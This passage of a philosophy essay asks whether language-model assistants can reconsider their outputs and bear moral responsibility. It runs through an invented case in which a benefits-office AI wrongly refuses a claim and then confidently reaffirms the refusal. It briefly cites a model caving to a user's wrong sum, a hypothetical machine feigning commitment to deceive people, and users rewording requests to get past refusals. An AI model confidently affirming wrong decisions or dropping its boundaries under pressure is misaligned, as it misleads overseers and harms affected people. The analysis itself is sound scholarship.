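# Whether AI systems can reconsider their own outputs, and who is responsible for them

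## What it means to reconsider and what it means to be responsible

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it. AI systems built on such models now write code, answer customers and draft official letters. Users often ask them to check an answer, say how sure they are, or hand a difficult decision to a person. How well the systems do any of this is an open question. People also dispute who is responsible for what the systems produce, and whether a system could itself be responsible. The two questions are connected because many philosophers think a responsible agent must be able to examine its own conduct and answer for it.

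An invented case helps distinguish the terms. A woman applies to a benefits office for housing support, which goes to people whose income over the last three months averaged less than 1,400 a month. She earned 1,250 in each month, and in one of them her employer also paid her 900 in back pay, which the office's rules exclude. The office's AI assistant counts the back pay, calculates an average of 1,550 and drafts a refusal. The caseworker types "are you sure?" The assistant replies that the figures are right and the refusal stands. The caseworker, who has forty files to get through that day, signs the letter without opening the payslips, and the woman goes without money she was entitled to.

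### Four senses of stepping back

The caseworker could be asking for at least four different things, and a system can do one of them without the others.

He may have wanted the assistant to revise the letter. If it had apologised and written an approval instead, the woman would have had her money, but the back pay might not have been the reason for the change, because a system that switches its answer whenever someone sounds doubtful will also switch the refusals it got right. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its own answer with no new information from tools, people or other models. Only experiments can show whether this makes answers better or worse.

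Or he may have wanted a judgement on whether the letter was right. The assistant could have put the chance at 60% and left every word as it was. That would be judging without revising, and the figure would be useful if the assistant's confidence were calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are correct. Producing and judging are also separate in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, a program in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. In each of eleven preprints, OSVerify found mistakes that the OpenAI model behind the preprints had overlooked. Running on an older model, it also found an error in a number theory manuscript in which three strong models had found nothing wrong over twelve rounds of review. So spotting mistakes seems to depend on how people organise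 the checking as well as on how good the model is.

Third, he may have wanted the assistant to hold back if it was unsure, either by declining to answer (abstention) or by passing the file to someone else (deferral). This too can happen without any judgement. If the office had set a rule that every file with an irregular payment goes to a senior colleague, the assistant would have deferred on this file without estimating its own error. Conversely, an assistant might rate a letter as only slightly more likely to be right than wrong and send it anyway, because nobody had set a threshold.

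To endorse an output is to accept it as one's own after examining the reasons for it. If the caseworker had opened the payslips, looked up the rule on back pay, misread it and concluded that the refusal was correct, he would have endorsed the letter and still been wrong. An assistant might correct the letter, give a well-calibrated figure and pass on the doubtful files without ever assessing whether the income rule is a good reason to turn this woman away. Experimenters can score revision, judgement and deferral against a known answer more easily than they can score endorsement, but theories of responsibility rely most on endorsement.

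### How a language model produces text

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and returns a probability for each token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A one-page letter takes several hundred runs.

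A conversation works the same way. The software keeps a transcript of alternating user messages and model replies, and each message and its reply make up a turn. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the input at every turn contains the whole previous conversation plus the new message, and that the reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so developers, or the company's own software, have to supply the earlier exchange again. When the caseworker types his question, the model therefore receives the claim, the payslips, the draft refusal and three new words. Every token of its reply depends on that draft, including the mistake in it.

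Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, often with checks and corrections, before the final answer. Those steps are not always in the model's input on the next turn. Anthropic keeps them by default on its recent models and removes them on older ones. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide shows them being dropped between turns, although the company also lets some models carry them forward. If the steps are kept, then when the caseworker at the benefits office asks "are you sure?", the assistant's input includes the working in which it added the back pay. If they are removed and the caseworker asks why it refused the claim, the assistant must put together an explanation from the finished letter and the file.

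Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how little a model may have settled in advance. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones, without first settling on an object. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. The assistant's "the refusal stands" could likewise be one of several possible replies, and regenerating it might produce an apology. Shanahan and colleagues note that an easy remedy is to have the system write the object down in a hidden monologue. A reasoning model's intermediate steps can do this if the software keeps them.

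*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues that language models can also be described at a higher level than next-token prediction. It grants that models are trained to predict the next token, and that saying so is more informative than saying they crunch numbers. But anyone who prefers the token description to the number-crunching one has already accepted that a higher-level description can be true and useful, and it is then unclear why they should stop at tokens. This argument seems right, and if it is, next-token prediction does not by itself rule out reconsidering. Showing that a model does reconsider would take separate evidence.

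### Reflective distance

Endorsement may involve more than checking. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) began from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and may also want to be rid of it. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thought that nobody could be a person without such volitions.

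His examples are two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to win. The wanton addict has the same craving but takes no side. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, neither has free will on this view, because the unwilling addict has a will he does not want and the wanton has no second-order volition for his will to match. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* distinguishes free will from freedom of action. Either addict can lack free will even if nobody is restraining or coercing him.

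Frankfurt's wanton can reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants, but he does not care whether his desires are worth having. If the assistant had reworked the sum ten times and caught the back pay, it would have deliberated well about how to apply the rule. A wanton could have done the same, so this would not show that the assistant is more than a wanton.

Christine Korsgaard argued in her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, that human beings can distance themselves from their desires. Other animals attend to the world and act on their desires. Human beings can turn their attention to the desire itself, and once they do, it no longer simply moves them. They have to ask, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" A reason, for Korsgaard, is whatever survives that question. She did not think that people see clearly into their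 own minds, and she held that knowledge of one's own mental states is no more certain than any other knowledge. Awareness of those states would not be enough anyway, because, as Thomas Nagel stresses in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, what reflection turns up always confronts the thinker with a new decision.

Korsgaard argues, following Kant, that questioning one's own motives ends in a principle that the agent adopts as her own law and that expresses how she sees herself. She gives the example of a lawyer who finds a rich client's latest will, which takes money from medical research and gives it to a worthless nephew. The lawyer could suppress the will. She would disapprove of herself for doing so, but she believes, following Hume, that people disapprove of injustice because it usually does harm, and this act would do none. She therefore decides that her disapproval is no real reason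 against it. Korsgaard replies that the lawyer's concern for usefulness is just another inclination, so the lawyer can also ask why it should move her. Unlike Frankfurt, Korsgaard argues that a human being cannot be a wanton, because even someone who acts on every passing desire is treating the desire of the moment as a reason.

"Are you sure?" can likewise be asked forever. The caseworker's idea of what a decent official owes a claimant might end the questioning for him. It is much harder to say whether anything could do the same for the assistant. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) applies Frankfurt's idea to AI and distinguishes self-reflection, which includes the power to change oneself as a result, from merely knowing facts about oneself or introspecting. In January 2025, Ward knew of no evaluation that tested AI systems for self-reflection.

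### Kinds of responsibility

The assistant's draft was among the causes of the refusal. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out, causing something is different from being morally responsible for it. A young child, for example, can cause an outcome without being open to blame for it. Moral responsibility may also come in several kinds. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes three. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, each assesses something different about an agent: character, judgement, or regard for others.

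An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or commitments. Signing unread letters may show that the caseworker is careless, but it shows less about him if he read every file until the office doubled his load. If the assistant tended towards refusal across thousands of files, that would be a disposition of some sort, but calling it a commitment would require further argument.

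An agent is answerable for an act if one can fairly ask the agent to justify it. The woman can ask the caseworker why he turned her down, and "the system said so" is an answer, though a poor one. The assistant will also give a justification, probably a more fluent one, but answerability requires that the request itself make sense. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title, observes that it makes no sense to demand that people justify their height, because height does not reflect their judgement of reasons. In Smith's view, people need not have consciously reflected on their reasons, as long as they had some. Whether the assistant is answerable therefore depends on whether the refusal reflects anything that deserves to be called judgement.

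Accountability goes further, to whether others can fairly blame the agent, sanction it or demand that it put things right. The caseworker can apologise and reopen the file, and the office can discipline him. The office can also withdraw the assistant or have its supplier retrain it, but that may be closer to repair than to sanction. In a 1962 essay that shaped much of this literature, P. F. Strawson wrote of people whom others see as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Philosophers now say that such people are exempt from blame. An excuse, by contrast, clears someone of one act but leaves them a responsible agent. The caseworker might have an excuse, but if blaming the assistant is out of place, that is more likely because it is exempt.

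Shoemaker and Smith disagree about whether these are separate kinds. Shoemaker describes a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He argues that her care reflects on who she is, but that it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, so the case shows attributability without answerability. Smith doubts that the care is without reasons. A mother who gave the boy up at birth would presumably not feel it, which suggests that the shared history justifies it. For Smith, answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and accountability is answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others. Smith admits to seeing no rational way to settle the disagreement over such cases. The disagreement matters for AI because, if Smith is right, a system that nobody can sensibly ask for a justification is not morally responsible at all.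 On Shoemaker's view, it could be responsible in one sense and not in another.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist when nobody is morally to blame. The law might make the office pay the woman her arrears even if everyone there had acted reasonably.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts hold that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if they had the right sort of control over it and knew certain things about it. Coercion defeats the first condition, and ignorance the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* notes that ignorance does so especially when it is not the agent's fault.

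An agent may control an act even if he could not have brought about a different result. Suppose a supervisor was standing by to make the caseworker sign if he hesitated. He did not hesitate, the supervisor did nothing, and signing still looks like his own act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used similar examples, also from Frankfurt, to argue that control depends on the process that actually led to the act. That process must be the agent's own and responsive to reasons. It must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and be capable of producing a different act when they change. Whether the caseworker's process qualifies depends on how one describes it. His habit of signing unread drafts would have given the same result whatever the payslips showed, but his broader judgement about how to spend a working day would surely have responded to news that the assistant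 was getting back pay wrong. Altering the payslips would probably alter the assistant's draft, which looks like a kind of responsiveness. But altering the tone of the caseworker's question might alter the draft too, even though tone is not a reason to grant or refuse anything.

The caseworker's best defence seems to be that he did not know the refusal was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things an agent may need to be aware of: what he is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. In its example, a man presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. He has an excuse, unless he threw away the operating booklet unread. Holly Smith called an earlier failure of this kind, which causes a person's own ignorance, a "benighting act". The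 caseworker seems to have committed one by leaving the payslips unopened.

Some philosophers argue that the caseworker is to blame for the benighting act of skipping the payslips only if he was aware at the time that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. He may not have been aware of this if the office had trained him to trust the assistant's arithmetic. Other philosophers reply that awareness can be dormant, meaning that a person can know something without thinking of it at the time. They say that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food is still to blame.

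The same dispute applies to the assistant. When it drafted the refusal, its input included the payslips and, we can suppose, the rule on back pay, and it could perhaps have stated the rule correctly if asked. Whether that is dormant awareness or more like a booklet in a drawer depends on one's view of awareness. If neither the caseworker nor the assistant meets both conditions, the case may leave the mismatch that *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes between the responsibility that seems called for and the amount anyone can properly bear.

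## Philosophical arguments on whether an AI system could be a responsible agent

Beckers (2023) proposed a formal definition of responsibility for machines in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. Its causal condition is that the agent's action caused the outcome, and its epistemic condition is that the agent was aware, in some form, of the action's possible moral consequences. Beckers states both conditions in terms of causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One can change a variable directly in such a model and work out what would have happened instead.

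A small model of the benefits office needs only three variables. Let D be 1 if the assistant drafts a refusal, C be 1 if the caseworker checks the payslips, and R be 1 if the woman goes without her money. If a check would have caught the mistake, then R = D × (1 − C). In the actual case D was 1 and C was 0, so R was 1. Changing D to 0 makes R 0, and so does changing C to 1. The draft and the failure to check therefore both count as causes. (Formal definitions of causation need more than this simple test, because sometimes a backup cause would have produced the same outcome anyway. There was no backup here.)

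The epistemic condition is harder to apply. If asked, the caseworker might have said that one unread refusal in fifty is wrong, so he had some awareness of the risk, and he could have lowered it by opening the payslips. The assistant can also give a figure when asked, such as a 60% chance of being right. It meets the condition about as well as the caseworker does, but only if stating such a figure counts as awareness. Settling that requires first specifying which states of a machine amount to awareness, which the equations do not do.

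### Knowing that an action is one's own

The philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián argued in 2021 that machines could in principle meet most of the control and knowledge requirements for responsibility. On his account, control means picking up the morally relevant features of a situation and responding to them. A machine doesn't need a detector for moral features to do this, since people have none either. People recognise from shouting and waving arms that a swimmer needs help, and a machine can register those signs too. Control also doesn't require conscious deliberation, because someone who jumps in to save the swimmer without thinking is still responding to a reason.

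Sebastián argues that machines could also have most of the knowledge an agent needs. They already predict the consequences of different options, sometimes better than people do. A machine could represent the moral significance of an act as a mapping from acts and circumstances to "permitted" or "forbidden", and adjust the mapping when it gets feedback. Sebastián holds that the awareness an agent needs is access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and for guiding action. He sees no direct need for phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience.

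The exception is awareness of one's own action. In his example, Marta takes a substance that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. The light in her room is bad, so she sees no change and sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going out with COVID-19. If Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows the fact but is still not to blame for going. For her to be to blame, she would have to think "I am going out with COVID-19". Philosophers call this kind of first-person thought *de se*, Latin for "of oneself".

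Sebastián imagines two robots in a room, one talking and one beeping, each of which knows every impersonal fact about the room. Each knows that one robot is beeping, but these facts don't tell it which robot it is. Knowing that requires first-person thought. Some philosophers explain first-person thought through conscious experience, and others through the way living things keep themselves going. Sebastián concludes that whether a machine could be responsible depends on which explanation is correct.

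Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, builds on this argument and adds the requirement that a responsible agent be aware of its own actions. She imagines Eva, who throws a cricket ball at a shop window without being aware that she is the one throwing it. A recording would be enough to establish Eva's legal responsibility, but asking her why she did it would not produce a reason, because she would deny having done it. Farina argues that awareness of one's own action presupposes a minimal self, a sense that one's experiences are one's own. A minimal self requires an ability to sense, so on her view the question of AI responsibility cannot be separated from that of AI consciousness.

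The best reply is that first-person knowledge affects behaviour, so people can test for it by looking at what a system does. In Ward's example, a system knows that systems of a certain type should send users regular updates, but it may send none if it does not know that it is of that type. The benefits office could run a similar test by including a notice in the assistant's input that the housing section's assistant has been counting back pay by mistake, and showing elsewhere in the input that it works in the housing section. An assistant that then corrected its own sums would have made the connection that Marta missed.

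Marta's case does not show that responsibility requires a sense of ownership, which Farina could say such an assistant still lacks. Her problem is that the neighbour's news has no effect on her decision about where to go. If she took the news into account and went to the cinema anyway, most people would blame her without asking what her self-awareness felt like.

### Whether a responsible agent has to feel anything

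In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines lack the feeling that moral agency requires. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz regards algorithms as a functional version of this, because they can do some of what moral agents do but feel nothing. She argues that understanding what it means to inflict pain takes experience of pain. In her view, an algorithm's values can at most be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that an entity that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.

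This does describe something missing from the assistant's draft. If the assistant had a setting that gave hardship a weight of 0.8, nobody would conclude that it cared about the woman's rent. But the step from pain to moral understanding is less secure. A person born without the ability to feel pain can learn that a punch hurts, and is to blame for throwing one. Véliz could fairly reply that such a person has other feelings to draw on, but this weakens the claim, because moral understanding of pain would then require having felt something, though not necessarily pain. It is not obvious why that should be enough when ordinary information is not. The wrong in the benefits case also seems to be largely that someone is denied what the rules entitle her to, which a caseworker who has never been short of money can understand.

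Other philosophers deny that consciousness is required. *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, the research group MINT's notice of an article by Jen Semler, lists four capacities needed for moral agency: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that an entity could have all four without being conscious. In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) accept that someone who harms another person knowingly seems more blameworthy than someone who does so unknowingly. They still hold that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary for it.

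Much of this disagreement depends on the difference between access consciousness (having information available for reasoning and action) and phenomenal consciousness (felt experience). Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters to responsibility. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against Levy on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds and, like Véliz, thinks that felt experience plays a part. But the intuition that awareness matters does not by itself support Véliz's view, because when people excuse someone for being unaware of a risk, they usually mean that the information was not available to that person, and a machine can have information available.

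### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, bases the case against machines on commitment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
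3. Agency of this kind constitutes free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the first premise by contrasting a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. The deceiver has committed to a course of action, however bad, and can defend or disown it. The person having the seizure has made no such commitment, so people do not normally blame them for the harm.

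Intentionality, in the second premise, is the philosophers' word for aboutness. A person who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about the dog that means something to her. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, the temperature of the room, but its reading has meaning only for the people who designed the scale or read it. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with a wrong reading is faulty. Keshet calls the person's kind of aboutness intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own. For example, someone who promises to help a friend move house can later recognise whether she kept the promise, and can own up to breaking it.

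The third premise is mostly Keshet's definition of "free will". He requires that agents act for reasons and regard their actions as their own, but their actions can still have physical causes.

The argument then depends on the fourth premise. Keshet supports it with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get their meaning if they connect only to other symbols. Models that also process images or sound have some connection to the world, but Keshet cites evidence that text still dominates what they produce. On ownership, he finds no single point of view in a language model from which it could endorse or disown an output.

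Keshet extends this to reasoning models, which may write out several solutions and choose the one that comes up most often or scores highest on some outside measure. He argues that this is statistical selection, because the model neither treats the alternatives as competing reasons nor adopts the winner as its own conclusion. On this view, if the benefits assistant had done the sum five ways and chosen the majority answer, the result would still not be its judgement.

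Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they cause, whatever the system is made of. On that view, if some state in the assistant had the same causal role as a belief has in a person, the assistant would have a belief. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is true, but it does not answer most functionalists, because they care about the causal organisation inside the system as well as its behaviour. Sekatskaya (2026) puts the functionalist case better in *Against Coercion*, arguing that a model trained to predict the next token may have learned more than token statistics, because the most efficient way to predict human text might be to build an internal model of what the text is about. Finding out whether a given network has done so requires research on its internals.

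Compatibilists think free will can exist in a world where everything has a cause. Keshet says he agrees with them about causes, but argues that language models fail even the compatibilist test because they do not recognise reasons as reasons. His evidence includes a model that generates a statement that promises ought to be kept and later a justification for breaking them, with no ability to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves in this way, so it is the inability to reconcile the two passages that would count against the model, and this could be tested by showing it both.

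### Sampling and choosing

The software usually draws each token at random, so the same request can produce different letters. Keshet also warns against mistaking this variety for a choice between alternatives, the point that gives his paper its title. He is right that randomness does not make something an author, since a roulette wheel's results are random too.

The fact that an AI system's output is sampled does not show that the system chooses nothing. Keshet's own list of sampling methods includes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and involves no chance. If random sampling were what prevented the assistant from choosing, switching to greedy decoding would let it choose, which nobody believes. The random draw also happens only after the model has computed the probabilities. Suppose the model has given "refuse" a probability of 0.97 and "approve" a probability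 of 0.02 before the software draws anything. If any part of the process counts as choosing, it is the part that produced those probabilities. Similarly, an official who decides to turn a claim down has still made a decision, even if a coin toss then settles whether to write "unfortunately" or "regrettably".

Random sampling sometimes replaces a decision, but one has to look at the probabilities to know when. If a model writing a decision letter gives "refuse" and "approve" a probability of about a half each, one random token could determine the whole letter, since the model continues from the text already there. This would be like an official tossing a coin to decide the claim itself.

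Keshet's description of training has a similar gap. He writes that models learn by continuing human text, and that sampling plays no part until people use them. That describes the first stage of training, but developers usually go on to train the model on its own outputs. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's outputs, a second model learns from the rankings to give each output a single score, and the developers adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores. Keshet therefore cannot base the fourth premise on the first stage of training alone, although none of this proves that a language model means what it writes.

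The remaining claim is that nothing in a language model has meaning for the model itself. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be entirely physical, but he does not say how to tell whether a physical system has it. Without a way to tell, the thermometer usefully illustrates one end of a scale, but it is hard to say how far along that scale a language model sits.

### Commitment as adapting to changed limits

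In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) agrees with Keshet that responsibility requires commitments, and proposes a way to test for them from outside. The proposal starts from the philosopher Raphaël Millière's criticism that current training produces "shallow alignment". Millière argues that developers reinforce surface behaviour, such as refusing certain requests or repeating safety phrases. The model does not learn to reason through conflicts between norms, so an attacker can set one norm against another, such as honesty against avoiding harm.

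For Fleig-Goldstein, following a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it. People sometimes break norms they are committed to, and others blame them when they do. A person is committed to a norm if they accept criticism for falling short of it and try to do better. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that finding commitments by looking for beliefs inside a model will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Methods for reading beliefs from a network's internal activity have failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence.

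The proposed test uses an idea from cognitive science called resource-rationality. Whether a strategy is rational in this sense depends on the goal, the environment and the system's constraints, such as its memory or the time it has. The resource-rational strategy is the best one that a system with these constraints could use. For example, a rule of thumb for chess may be the best strategy available to a program that looks five moves ahead but a poor one for a program that looks fifty ahead. If enough real physical constraints are listed, any system's behaviour counts as the best it could do, so it is more informative to examine what happens when someone changes the constraints.

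Fleig-Goldstein uses the term "meta-reflection" for a system's ability to stay resource-rational in pursuing a goal when its constraints change. This capacity is unbounded if the system can adapt to changes in any of its constraints, and bounded if it can adapt to changes in only some of them. A chess program that gains the memory to look fifty moves ahead but keeps using its old rule of thumb has failed to adapt. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to it.

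Commitments differ in strength. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and there is nothing else, or when refusing would be rude. Another eats it only when starving on a desert island. A third would rather die. Let F be the set of conditions under which a person breaks the commitment. The first vegan's F contains hunger with no alternative, social awkwardness and starvation. The second vegan's contains only starvation, and the third's is empty. Person a is more strongly committed than person b when F(a) is a proper subset of F(b), meaning that b breaks the commitment in every condition where a does, and in at least one more.

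This does not rank every pair of people. If one person eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else, and another only to avoid embarrassing a host, neither person's set of conditions contains the other's. Counting the conditions would not help, because they are not comparable units. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the result is a partial order, which seems right for people too.

The test can also distinguish between two people who both eat meat on the island, one who thinks she is doing wrong and another who thinks veganism has an exception for survival. Training that strengthened their willpower might lead the first to refuse the meat, but it would make no difference to the second, who was already following her own norm.

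With a language model, the simplest way to change a constraint is to change the prompt, since the input text is part of the model's physical state at that moment. Fleig-Goldstein gives the example of two OpenAI models asked for the sum of 3 + 3. GPT-3 would correctly answer 6 but might apologise and agree when a user insisted on 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's persistence as a real though limited commitment to norms of rationality. By contrast, some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, draw one with an elephant, apologise, and draw the elephant again.

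An experiment on the benefits assistant could go further than these examples. The experimenters would choose the goal themselves, such as reaching the right decision on 500 files with known answers, and then change one limit at a time. They could make the task harder by having the caseworker insist that back pay counts, allowing fewer intermediate steps, or burying the income rule in the middle of a long file. They could make it easier by adding a calculator. Each time, they would compare the assistant's accuracy with the best they could get from any strategy under the same limit. They would also look for signs of extra work, such as longer reasoning, because a system can hold its accuracy steady by trying harder. Fleig-Goldstein compares this to a duck that keeps its speed against a current by paddling faster under the water. Changing the font would serve as a control, because it gives the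 assistant nothing to adapt to.

The difficult part would be comparing the assistant with the best possible strategy, because experimenters can try many strategies but cannot easily know that they have found the best one. In practice, they would be measuring how well the assistant adapts compared with other known ways of doing the job.

A more serious problem is that adapting well to changed limits might show that a system is skilled at pursuing a goal without showing that it endorses the goal. Frankfurt's wanton addict, who does not care which of his desires wins, could still be very resourceful about getting the drug. Fleig-Goldstein considers a similar case, a machine that recycles only to win people's trust so that it can mislead them later, and says that it is committed to recycling as part of a larger commitment to deceiving them. This answer is consistent, but it means that having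 a commitment implies very little about a system. On the same account, a toaster that ordered its own bread when it ran out would be committed to toasting. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, adding that weak commitments do not make anything a responsible agent.

Whether a system is responsible depends on where its commitment fails. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that people already sort such failures by whether the agent could reasonably improve. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket. One who repeatedly drives drunk should lose his licence, because he has shown he is not competent to drive. An assistant that mistakenly counted back pay because nobody had given it the rule would resemble the first driver. If it apologised every time but kept counting back pay, it would resemble the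 last. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that current systems depend on human monitoring wherever they cannot correct themselves, and that people cannot hold them accountable to that extent.

### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

Sarma argues that no amount of such testing could make an optimising system an agent. According to Sarma, a system that responds to norms must treat some boundaries as categorical, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them, and must be able to stop outright when it is about to cross one. Training that combines everything into one score rules out both. If accuracy adds 100 to the score, the system will give up that accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. It also cannot stop outright, because a refusal is just another output, which the system produces when refusing scores highest.

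Sarma uses a regress argument to claim that a system needs a separate alarm. Any finite system sometimes goes wrong, so it needs a way to detect its errors. If the alarm worked by reasoning, it would rely on the same faculties that may have failed, and would need an alarm of its own. Sarma concludes that the alarm has to interrupt without reasoning, as pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove. An outside filter that blocks certain outputs does not count as such an alarm, because the system it restrains still does not respond to the norm.

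A model's training objective is distinct from the mechanism that training produces. When the benefits assistant drafts a letter, it runs its trained network without consulting the score from its training. Ward notes that an agent trained on a reward may not adopt the reward as its goal, and Sekatskaya also separates the training objective from the mechanism. Sarma uses the same distinction to explain why people are not mere optimisers. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but the mechanisms it produced in people follow their own logic and do not constantly calculate fitness. If that is enough to show that people are not mere optimisers, it is hard to see why it could not in principle show the same of a trained network. Such a network might have learned to treat some acts as out of the question.

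Sarma has some evidence that networks have not done so. Users get models to drop their refusals by rewording a request, which suggests that the boundary was not categorical. But the vegan who eats meat on the island also drops a boundary, and Sarma treats human lapses as failures to use a capacity that people still have. Sarma adds that outside observation can show that the alarm is absent but never that it is present. On those terms, a model's failures count against it but its successes cannot count in its favour.

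Sekatskaya reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that current models are arguably already weakly reasons-responsive. Under Fischer and Ravizza's standard, an agent is weakly reasons-responsive if it has a mechanism that, in at least one alternative situation, would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. Developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these demands often conflict. Sekatskaya's example is judging a friend's mediocre novel, where complete honesty would be unkind. No fixed rule settles such cases, so a model that handles them must be tracking what people have reason to want.

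That may well be true, but the standard is very low. The benefits assistant would meet it if even one possible change to the payslips led it to approve the claim for the right reason, even if it also changed its answer whenever the caseworker sounded annoyed. For control, Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and an assistant that responds to tone as well as payslips has not shown such a pattern. Sekatskaya herself places current models partway along a continuum towards fully fledged agency, and thinks that genuine digital agents would also need stable personalities and lasting memories.

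The two positions are less directly opposed than they look. Sarma's standard is so high that no observation could show that anything meets it, while Sekatskaya's is so low that meeting it shows little about responsibility. The useful question, which lies between these standards, is how regularly a model's answer follows the reasons and how often it follows something else.

### What evidence could settle

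An experiment could test whether the assistant responds to reasons. Researchers could give it many versions of the same claim file, changing the payslips and the rule in some and only the caseworker's tone or the claimant's name in others. If the assistant responds to reasons, its answer should change in the first group when the change matters to the claim, and stay the same in the second.

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, breaks answerability for one's claims into six capacities. The subject guides itself by the norms of a practice, forms commitments about what is so, keeps them over time, notices when they conflict with each other or with new evidence, revises them when they prove mistaken, and can explain all this to others. Rousse stresses the difference between revising a claim because it was mistaken and merely shifting when new input arrives. An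 experimenter could test for this difference by telling the assistant, with equal confidence, that it had made a mistake in files where it had and in files where it had not. An assistant that revises because it was mistaken should also get the next file with back pay right, without another reminder.

Evidence of this kind bears on Keshet's claim that models do not respond to reasons, on whether models have the self-locating knowledge Ward describes, and on the limits of any commitments a model has. It would not show whether anything means something *to* the model in Keshet's sense, or whether the model feels anything, because people do not agree on what intrinsic meaning or experience looks like from the outside.

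Even if people agreed completely about the assistant's abilities, they would still disagree about what responsibility is for. Fleig-Goldstein ties responsibility closely to dependable competence, much as a driving licence is tied to the ability to drive. This works well if the purpose is to decide whom to trust with a task, and in that case the assistant's lack of feeling is no objection. But the view oddly implies that someone who can never improve is incompetent and so not blameworthy. Most people would see an official who enjoyed refusing poor people and could not be talked out of it as an especially clear case for blame.

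Sebastián understands responsibility differently, as a matter of what an agent deserves for the regard it showed to others in its past actions. Someone who shares this view has a reason to ask whether the assistant had any regard for the woman, and perhaps whether anything could be good or bad for the assistant. Véliz's worry about feeling matters much more on this view than it does for a licence.

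The woman may mainly want someone to answer for the refusal, and to still answer for it when she appeals. Rousse's requirement that commitments last over time matters most for this. The caseworker will probably remember the file next month, or can at least see his signature on the letter and accept that he signed it. The assistant will start a new conversation with only what the office's software gives it, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

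## Philosophical arguments on which people are responsible when the system is not

If the benefits assistant is not responsible for the refusal, most people would next consider holding its maker or user responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that holding either one responsible can be unjust when a machine learns.

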